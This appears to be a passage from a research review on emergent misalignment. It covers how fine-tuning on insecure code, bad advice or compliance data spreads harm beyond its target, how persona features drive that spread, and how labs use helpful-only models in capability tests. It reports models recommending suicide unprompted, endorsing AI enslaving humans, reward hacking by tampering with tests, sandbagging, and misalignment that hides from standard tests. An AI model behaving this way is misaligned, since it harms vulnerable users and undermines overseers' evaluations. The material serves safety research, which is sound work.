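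The experiment also can't show whether any model became less safe than it was before alignment. Mushtaq and colleagues compared every result with the aligned model and did not test the base models, so nobody can calculate a return fraction from their scores. Yu and colleagues found a 16% refusal rate in a pretrained Mistral-7B, six points above Mistral's remaining 10% on cybersecurity, but they used different requests and scoring, and either difference could easily account for the gap.

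### Overlap as a warning sign

If developers could predict where the damage would spread, they could test those subjects first. Mushtaq and colleagues looked for a predictor in the aligned models' activations. They took 200 prompts from each subject and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, in a fairly early layer where previous research suggests the model computes whether to refuse. They then calculated the main direction along which the activations for cybersecurity prompts varied, did the same for safety, and used cosine similarity to compare each direction with the activations for the other subjects. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

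In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other subject. The unlearning results had roughly the same pattern.

There is a plausible reason for this. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) argues that two requests with similar representations will push the weights in similar directions during training. A toy model makes the point more exact. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse a request is

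s = w · h,

where h is the request's internal representation and w is a set of trainable weights. A training step of size η that lowers s for request A changes w by −η h_A. The tendency to refuse A then changes by −η(h_A · h_A), and the tendency to refuse another request, B, changes by −η(h_A · h_B). Dividing the second change by the first gives

spillover ratio = (h_A · h_B) / (h_A · h_A),

which is exactly the cosine similarity if the two vectors have the same length. A similarity of 0.5 would then mean that B lost half as much as A.

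Spillover between A and B is the same in both directions in the toy model, but it wasn't in Mistral or Qwen. In Mistral, unlearning cybersecurity refusals affected safety with a ratio of 0.5, while unlearning safety refusals affected cybersecurity with a ratio of 1.0. In Qwen, the two ratios were 0.08 and 1.0. Similarity between the subjects can't by itself explain this difference. One possible explanation is that a refusal rate doesn't change in proportion to the underlying tendency to refuse. A push that would turn borderline refusals into compliance can leave refusals unchanged where the model refuses by a wide margin, and Mistral's aligned score of 67 on cybersecurity suggests that many of its refusals there were borderline. Another possible explanation is the greater variety of the safety data.

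The evidence that overlap predicts spillover is weak. The study compares only two target subjects, one narrow and one broad, so almost any measure that ranked safety as the broader subject would have matched the results. The researchers analysed the overlap after observing the spillover, give no correlation coefficient, and describe the pattern only for Mistral. Even in Mistral, toxicity fits the pattern poorly, since its score fell by only 3.5 points after safety unlearning despite the supposedly broad overlap. In Qwen, unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered the sensitive-content score by 10 points, more than it lowered the safety score, although both changes were small.

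A convincing test would use many target subjects and publish the predicted ranking before any unlearning. It would also check whether overlap predicts better than simpler measures, such as the variety of the training requests. Until someone runs such a test, high overlap is a good reason to examine a subject closely, but subjects with low overlap are still worth checking.

### Putting the other refusals back into training

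Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to limit the damage from the safety target with a retain set, a form of replay. They mixed in refusals from the other subjects, along with ordinary harmless requests and answers so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. The next table shows the effect on the two subjects that had been most affected in Mistral.

| Model and method | Bias: aligned | Bias: no retain set | Bias: retain set | Cybersecurity: aligned | Cybersecurity: no retain set | Cybersecurity: retain set |
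|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unlearning | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 67 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, fine-tuning | 96.5 | 45 | 96 | 67 | 17 | 99 |
| Qwen, unlearning | 100 | 62 | 70 | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 100 | 34.5 | 85 | 93 | 5 | 75 |

Adding a retain set to unlearning restored all of Mistral's lost cybersecurity refusals but only 30% of its lost bias refusals. In Qwen, it restored about half of the lost cybersecurity refusals and a fifth of the lost bias refusals. Adding a retain set to ordinary fine-tuning worked much better, restoring nearly all of the lost bias refusals in Mistral and more than three-quarters in Qwen.

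The difference probably arises because refusals in different subjects share much of their wording. Unlearning makes phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" less probable in one subject while the retain set makes them more probable in others, so the two parts of the training work against each other. Fine-tuning on compliant answers has no term that directly penalises those phrases. The researchers did not test this explanation.

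Fine-tuning with the retain set overshot in one case. Mistral refused 67% of the cybersecurity requests before any intervention and 99% afterward. Its privacy score rose from 28 to 43. Even if these changes look like improvements, they are also unintended for a developer who wanted the other subjects left alone. They did not come from a general increase in caution, because Mistral's refusal rate on a test of harmless requests fell from 42% to 11.5%.

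The retain set's other drawbacks were small. It raised targeted safety refusals in Mistral by four points after unlearning and two after fine-tuning, so the removal was slightly less complete. In Qwen, it raised them by three points after fine-tuning and lowered them by two after unlearning. MMLU scores changed by less than one point in Mistral, but in Qwen they fell by a further 1.3 points after unlearning and 2.5 after fine-tuning.

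These figures are favourable because the researchers reported the best results from several mixtures, and the retain set covered the same subjects they tested afterwards. It is unknown whether the retain set would protect a subject that nobody thought to include, and that matters more to a developer who can't list in advance every kind of request a model ought to refuse. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model could learn a harmful behaviour narrowly if training included a penalty for departing from its original output. Their result supports the idea that a narrow change is possible, but only if something in the training keeps the model's other behaviour from changing.

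### Spillover or emergent misalignment?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, and in their tables they highlight any untargeted subject where the effect exceeded 15%. A fall in untargeted refusals is certainly spillover as this report defines it, but the term "emergent misalignment" implies something more, such as malicious answers to people who asked for nothing harmful.

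Most of the tests couldn't detect whether a model tended to cause harm without being asked. A model that helps with a cyberattack when asked has lost a refusal, but it may still give honest and considerate answers to ordinary questions. The researchers measured refusals of harmless requests but did not check whether the models' answers to everyday questions had become deceptive or hostile.

The bias results are the strongest support for the label "emergent misalignment". The judge found bias or toxicity in 60.5% of Mistral's responses to the bias prompts after safety unlearning, up from 3.5% before. The 2025 preprint, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, includes an example from Qwen in which a user describes a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asks which one is a religious extremist. The aligned model declined to label either. After safety unlearning, the model suggested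 that the Muslim friend might be stricter, because Muslims attend special prayers on holy days. This answer is prejudiced, and its subject is far from physical safety.

Yet the question invites a prejudiced answer, and the correct response, that nobody can tell from the information given, closely resembles a refusal. A model trained to stop refusing might name one of the two friends simply because it no longer says "it is unclear", without having become more hostile to Muslims. If so, it should choose each group about equally often when the descriptions give no clue. If it had become more prejudiced, it should follow the stereotype in a larger share of its choices than the aligned model does. Mushtaq and colleagues report only the share of biased or toxic responses, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

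## Fine-tuning on insecure code and bad advice

The term "emergent misalignment" comes from an experiment that was not intended to remove refusals. Betley and colleagues (preprint February 2025, published in *Nature* January 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to harmless requests. Training a model not to refuse might have similarly broad effects, but the comparison is imperfect because insecure code is itself harmful, while compliant answers need not be.

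### Insecure code and eight questions

The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python programming help with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. After training, the researchers asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, above 50 for coherence.

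According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news release on the *Nature* paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time and gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions the original researchers had selected because they elicited interesting behaviour. On 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and the original eight questions, they found 7.5% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The two models' average alignment scores differed by 32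 points on "What is your wish?" but by only two points on a question from someone fed up with their husband.

This unevenness is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) recorded a model's internal activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### The same code for a different reason

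Training on insecure code doesn't always have this effect. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. One interpretation is that fine-tuning reinforces the motives that would explain an answer. Helpfulness would explain giving insecure code to a class that asked for it, but not slipping it into someone's program.

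A referee for *Nature* suggested a simpler explanation in the published *Peer Review File*. The mention of a class may be such a strong cue that the model learns to produce flawed code only when the cue is present. The control can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the code's vocabulary alone doesn't cause the effect, since both copies learned from the same code. Betley and colleagues had also removed comments and security-related terms from the dataset.

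*Conditional misalignment* (2026) later gave the referee's explanation some support. It examined three common remedies for broad misalignment, including inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Like the security-class requests, this gives the model an innocent reason for a bad answer. The remedies appeared to work in standard tests, but the misalignment returned when a prompt contained certain cues from the training context. A model trained on security-class requests could therefore pass the standard test and still be misaligned in other contexts.

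The effect is not specific to programming, since Betley and colleagues also produced it by training a model to continue lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on ordinary numbers did not cause it, nor did training on numbers a model had generated under a benign instruction.

### Bad advice and smaller models

Insecure code was a poor way to study the effect in open models. Only about 6% of answers from Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen-Coder-32B were misaligned, and a third were incoherent. Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. A model with 14 billion parameters trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to about 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent. Turner and colleagues also found the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters.

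The rates may be higher partly because the training and test questions were now more alike, with both consisting of people asking for advice in ordinary English. But the models also gave misaligned answers unrelated to the subject they were trained on. About 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on sports advice had nothing to do with sport.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested more subject areas in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any area made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, when someone needed money quickly,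 a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley and colleagues did. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, perhaps because some models trained on obvious errors gave absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent.

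They also varied the proportion of bad examples. Training on health advice caused some misalignment when a quarter of it was wrong, while training on code did so only when the proportion reached three-quarters. Few companies would knowingly train on so much bad advice, but a dataset written by a model could contain that much without anyone noticing.

### Personas inside the model

To find out why narrow training had such broad effects, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a small number of components from a very large set:

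activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at that moment. Most strengths are zero, which makes it easier to work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers selected the 1,000 whose average strength had risen most on the test questions, then tested whether each one affected behaviour. They did this by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

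new activation = old activation + αdᵢ.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. This test left ten features with a strong influence on misalignment.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Several of the other features related to sarcasm or satire, and one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

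One proposed explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, some of which are much more likely than a careful assistant to give bad advice. Fine-tuning on a bad-advice dataset strengthens those characters because this lowers the training loss. The same characters also behave badly in other situations, so the model starts to do so as well.

A toy calculation makes the argument more concrete. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture of two characters, a careful assistant with 99% of the weight and a villain with 1%. The villain gives bad medical advice half the time, and the assistant does so one time in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, seeing one piece of bad advice raises the villain's weight to

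(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

Fine-tuning also favours whatever makes the training answers more probable, though it doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. The calculation may also explain why the security class made a difference. If a user asks for insecure code to show to students, the assistant and the villain are about equally likely to supply it, so the example leaves their weights almost unchanged.

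Experiments with reinforcement learning support this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer, so it had no villainous text to copy, but it still became misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or well-known jailbreak characters.

A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), looked instead at the features that had weakened. Many of them were related to answering questions or giving practical advice. The feature that had weakened most was especially active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. However, weakening many of these features in the original model caused little misalignment.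 Bad-advice training therefore seems both to strengthen characters that cause harm and to weaken the assistant character that would otherwise suppress them.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one jailbreak feature produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a feature related to the assistant's role cut misalignment from 23% to under 2%.

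Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked as likely causes could produce misalignment by themselves, and how much a feature rose did not predict its effect. Still, these features did far better than randomly chosen ones, which almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a different kind of test. Removing a small set of persona directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. The training therefore probably draws on something already in the model.

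It is less clear whether ordinary human writing could trigger the effect. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents made the models incoherent but rarely misaligned. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote on the same themes made up to 10.8% of the models' answers misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B the rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents, so both the subject matter and the form of the text seem to matter.

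### Twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein doubted that the effect was as general as these results suggest. They trained copies of 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separate copies on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and a language model scored the completions. They counted a model as consistently misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code in both training runs.

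Only two models met this standard, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and they were among the largest. Three others met it in one run. The standard is strict enough to exclude Llama-3.1-70B, which passed easily in one run and narrowly missed in the other (p = 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05). The study therefore shows that insecure code has an inconsistent effect on open models, but it doesn't show that the other ten were unaffected.

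Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the size of GPT-4o is an estimate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with size in eight open models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the study could not test Schreiber and Goldstein's suggestion that the effect becomes consistent above 200 billion.

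Domingues and colleagues trained each model on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For instance, if a model deceived people in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all the behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. In Qwen3.8-27B, the LoRA training could adjust the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited its effect.

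They also found that the original eight questions can miss real changes. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the scale above. The eight questions were better for comparing the overall size of the effect, as their results correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across all eight behaviours. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that vague concepts and fragile datasets lead misalignment researchers, including those studying this effect, to read too much into what models do.

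Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with higher initial alignment scores lost more points during insecure-code training. This resembles Ji and colleagues' finding that the models with the most safety training declined the most. But a higher initial score did not predict a larger gap between the copies trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code. Well-aligned models may therefore be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, or may just have more points to lose.

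### Stopping early

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had learned 93% of the coding skill on average. OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers made its training steps much smaller instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

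The method probably makes early stopping look somewhat better than it is. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and a larger test might have detected misalignment sooner. Choosing the latest copy that passed also favours copies that passed by luck.

Early stopping worked much less well when the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned before they had learned 90% of the task, as measured by training loss. Part of the reason is that the test questions were about harm and human safety, which are close to what the models learned from the medical data. This is a serious limit on early stopping, because refusals of harmful requests are also closely related to those subjects.

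Stopping early may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under three such instructions, Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the 52–53% for the fully trained model and well above the 21–27% for the copy trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

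### When the good answers are longer

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the effect survives repeated training in opposite directions. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the sequence with the two kinds of advice swapped. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned, but the second round, after the safe advice, had little effect.

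The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, so the apparent immunity had come from the difference in length rather than from the safe content.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of training turned sharply at about the point when a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn in the first round, but it didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers, and they did not see it again in later rounds.

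These results are a good reason to match the length and style of answers in experiments that reverse earlier training. They are weaker evidence against emergent misalignment itself, because Rao and colleagues reproduced the initial effect and say their results do not imply that it is absent. They also used only one model and mainly one dataset.

### Misaligned models that still refuse

One *Nature* referee thought the effect was less surprising than it seemed. Researchers had already found a refusal direction that works across many subjects, so the referee expected narrow training to weaken refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusals prevent misuse, whereas their models gave harmful answers to harmless requests. They added that a model they had trained to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently.

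Schreiber and Goldstein's replication provides good evidence for this distinction. The table gives GPT-4o's scores out of 100, with higher scores meaning better behaviour.

| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on a deception test | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Sentence completions | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
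| Refusal of harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Honesty fell by almost half, while refusals hardly changed. The size of some of these drops depends on which model is used for comparison. Training on secure code made the model more truthful, so the copy trained on insecure code scored 19.5 points lower on truthfulness than the secure-code copy but only 12 points lower than the original. Domingues and colleagues also found small average changes in refusal across their eight models, from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.8. Vetter and colleagues did find weaker refusal features, but they measured them on open-ended questions, few of which call for a refusal.

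The referee also objected to the word "emergent" and had earlier suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. Betley and colleagues defended their term by saying that AI researchers commonly call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Yet in the same exchange they cited Turner and colleagues' results with half-billion-parameter models as evidence that the effect is widespread. Finding that the effect becomes more frequent with model size is weaker than finding that small models lack it, so the referee's case against the name seems stronger than the case against the discovery.

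These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's honesty and apparent motives while leaving its refusals almost intact. Assuming the original model wrote almost no insecure code, the figures in the *Nature* paper give a spillover ratio of 20/80, or 0.25, on the eight selected questions and about 0.08 on the 48 questions fixed in advance.

Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice does not isolate the effect of removing refusals, because the training examples were themselves harmful. The broad misalignment could come from what those examples taught, without any loss of earlier safety training. Results from base models make this explanation more likely. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in a base model trained on insecure code, although they had to phrase their questions as a programming task. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment in one of two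 runs for each of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base. These models had no alignment training to undo, so the harmful examples must have made them worse than their own baseline.

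## Models trained only to comply

Training on insecure code or bad advice teaches a model to give harmful answers to harmless requests, while compliance training teaches it to grant harmful requests. If losing refusals were enough to damage a model's character, a model trained only to comply should also start to mistreat people who ask for nothing harmful. The evidence, mainly from GPT-4o, shows worse character in a few areas, some of them serious, but not the general malice that followed training on insecure code.

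### Helping with harm and volunteering it

As a control, Betley and colleagues used a copy of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests, which they cited in their reply to the *Nature* referee. They compared this "jailbroken" model with the insecure-code model on harmful requests and open-ended questions. They reported that the two behaved "very differently", so compliance training did not reproduce the effect of insecure code. But that phrase describes the kind of behaviour, not the size of the gap, so compliance training may still have caused a smaller change in character.

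The control needs two tests because a model can help people who want to do harm without suggesting harm itself. Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish these behaviours with a sentence-completion test whose prompts do not lead towards a harmful answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed one sentence with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down and confronting them with a gun. Nobody had asked for violence, so willingness to obey can't explain the second answer.

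### A helpful-only GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had made for internal evaluations and trained to comply from the start. Its developers removed safety-related requests and refusals from the data used to turn the base model into an assistant. They then used a reward model to train it to answer every request, including those that OpenAI's rules would normally forbid, such as requests for cruel insults or instructions for self-harm.

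Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of this model's answers were misaligned on the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used to measure emergent misalignment. In about half of those answers, the model responded to a harmless question about a problem in the user's life by recommending suicide, with detailed instructions. Most of the others were unsolicited lists of insults and reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The questions also covered power and the model's opinion of humans, but the researchers found no general misalignment across them.

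The 7% average understates the problem for the people most at risk. Four of the 44 test questions (about 9%) came from vulnerable users. If all the suicide recommendations were answers to those four, and each question had equal weight, the model recommended suicide in about 38% of its answers to them (3.5/9.1).

Wang and colleagues think this behaviour is probably a generalisation from the helpful-only training. The harmful answers closely resemble those the model had learned to give on request, but it now gave them to people who had not asked. This needs explaining, since training a person to answer every question about poisons would not normally lead them to recommend poison. The model may have learned which kinds of content earned a reward more thoroughly than it learned that the user had to request them.

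The missing safety examples could also be responsible. An ordinary assistant learns from such examples how to respond to someone in distress, but this model never saw them. Testing the model after the filtered training but before the reward for answering everything would help separate the two explanations. If it already recommended suicide at that stage, the reward could not be the original cause.

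### Harmless data that made it worse

Further training on harmless data could worsen the helpful-only model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary human-written data, its misalignment score rose to as much as about 20%, three times the original level, while its answers stayed coherent. The study's human-written datasets included solutions to mathematics problems, code, and general questions and answers. Most of the misaligned answers were of the same kinds as before, so the training seems to have strengthened existing tendencies without creating new ones.

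The misalignment score stayed about the same or fell after fine-tuning on good answers that a model had written. It rose after training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a programming task by tampering with the tests, but again only in the areas where the model was already misaligned. By contrast, training on bad advice or insecure code made the helpful-only model broadly misaligned, in nearly the same pattern as the safety-trained GPT-4o.

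By contrast, the safety-trained model gave misaligned answers after training on the human-written data only when many of its answers had also become incoherent. Versions that stayed within the researchers' limits on incoherence gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever dataset they were trained on. Safety training may have protected the model, or the model may have had no existing tendency to recommend suicide for the new data to strengthen.

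Wang and colleagues suspect that the style of the human-written text was part of the problem. They had GPT-4o make minimal changes to the answers in four of the datasets. Many of the changes were almost imperceptible, but training on the rewritten answers caused less incoherence and less misalignment. Training may disrupt a model more when it uses text the model would have been unlikely to write itself. The human-written data also did little to activate the "toxic persona" feature linked to bad-advice training, which is further evidence that the two effects have different causes.

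The researchers did not investigate the threefold rise further. They do not know whether it is specific to this model or common among models that are already slightly misaligned, but they say it may be connected to earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. With only one helpful-only GPT-4o, we cannot tell how much the results depend on the particular requests in its compliance training. For example, a version that was never trained to give self-harm instructions might not have recommended suicide.

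### Does refusal training limit the damage from bad advice?

Wang and colleagues also used the helpful-only model to test whether safety training changes how a model responds to fine-tuning on harmful examples. They gave it the same supervised fine-tuning on bad advice and insecure code as the ordinary GPT-4o. Both models became highly misaligned, and safety training made no meaningful difference in either direction.

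The helpful-only model had no refusal training, yet it became about as misaligned as the model that did. This counts against the idea that training on bad advice causes emergent misalignment by undoing refusal training. Base models also became misaligned after training on insecure code, which is consistent with this result. The result also gives little reason to expect a model's refusals to protect the rest of its character from harmful supervised data.

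OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini and a helpful-only version of it for inaccurate answers in one of four areas: code, health, law or car maintenance. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that both versions became misaligned and that the effect was stronger in the helpful-only version.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset supplies the bad answers, however unlikely the model was to produce them. A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model behaves badly with probability p, and training adjusts only the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With a step size of η, one step of each kind of training raises the log-odds by

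supervised fine-tuning on a bad answer: η(1 − p)

reinforcement learning that rewards bad behaviour: ηp(1 − p), on average.

The extra p appears because the model is rewarded only when it behaves badly. If p is 0.1% in one model and 7% in another, the supervised steps are almost equal, at 0.999η and 0.93η. The reinforcement-learning steps are 0.001η and 0.065η, so with that method the second model initially learns about 65 times faster. The real grader rewarded inaccuracy, not malice, so the calculation applies only to the extent that the inaccurate answers came from a malicious character.

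Two details of the experiment complicate the comparison. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused some kinds of request, although it was often easier to jailbreak in those areas than the ordinary version, so the two models differed less than one might expect from their names. The researchers also scored each model at the latest point in training where it stayed below their limits on incoherent answers. If the helpful-only model stayed coherent for longer, it would have received more of the harmful training before being scored, which could explain part of its higher misalignment.

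### Never taught to refuse, or taught and then changed

The jailbroken GPT-4o was a finished, aligned model before Betley and colleagues changed it. The helpful-only GPT-4o never had safety training, so only the jailbroken model is direct evidence about removing refusals. The return fraction doesn't apply to the helpful-only model, because later training had no alignment gain to reverse. That model's 7% is spillover from learning to comply, not a result of losing earlier safety training.

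The two kinds of model could respond differently to vulnerable users. An aligned model has learned how to respond to someone in distress, and brief compliance training may leave much of that intact, just as brief fine-tuning seems to suppress refusals without erasing what underlies them. A model trained only to comply never learned this, so the 7% may overestimate the harm from removing an aligned model's refusals. It could also be an underestimate if removing refusals disrupts other things the model learned alongside them. Testing this would require two versions of the same base model, one trained only to comply and the other aligned first and then trained to comply with the same requests. Both would then be given the same open-ended questions.

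Developers' terms often don't distinguish models that never learned to refuse from models whose refusals were removed. OpenAI researchers have used "helpful-only" both for a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training and for a version of the open model gpt-oss whose refusals they later removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, refers to a helpful-only snapshot "with harmlessness safeguards removed". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to a variant with "reduced safety training". Neither phrase makes clear whether the model had learned to refuse before it became helpful-only.

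Models can also refuse without refusal training. OpenAI used no safety data to make its helpful-only version of o3-mini, but the model still refused in some areas, perhaps because it kept some of the refusals that models learn in pretraining.

### Why laboratories build them

Developers need compliant models to measure dangerous abilities. A model's refusal to help with a biological weapon doesn't show whether it could help someone who found a way past its refusals. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested a version without refusals.

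Anthropic faced the same problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which did not show whether it was able to do the task. The helpful-only version attempted it, but Anthropic reports that this version remained well below the ability needed to run such an operation by itself.

These tests rest on the assumption that a helpful-only model has the same abilities as the released model and differs only in its willingness to use them. Anthropic relied on this assumption for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It expected the helpful-only version and the final model to have broadly similar risk-relevant capabilities, but did not directly compare their performance. If compliance training also changes a model's disposition, the results could be wrong even when its knowledge is unchanged.

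Leftover reluctance is one source of error. The helpful-only Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, and the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 occasionally did so. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It had a model grade 500 transcripts from the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the grader was reliable, finding no clear case in 500 makes a true rate above about 0.6% unlikely. But the audit covered only what the model wrote, so it could have missed sandbagging that left no sign in the text.

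A model may also be too agreeable to do its best work. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1, mostly in an earlier helpful-only version, found that it gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until they challenged it. It presented guesses as figures, overstated what its designs could achieve and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the final model too, but says they may be worse in the helpful-only version. It also says it is working on remedies.

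This could make a model seem safer than it is. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, partly because of its weak ideas, poor judgment and poor calibration. If helpful-only training caused some of those weaknesses, a person who got past the released model's safeguards might receive better help than the testers did. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final model. Still, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an upper limit on what an attacker could obtain, and this possible bias is a reason not to use helpful-only models that way.

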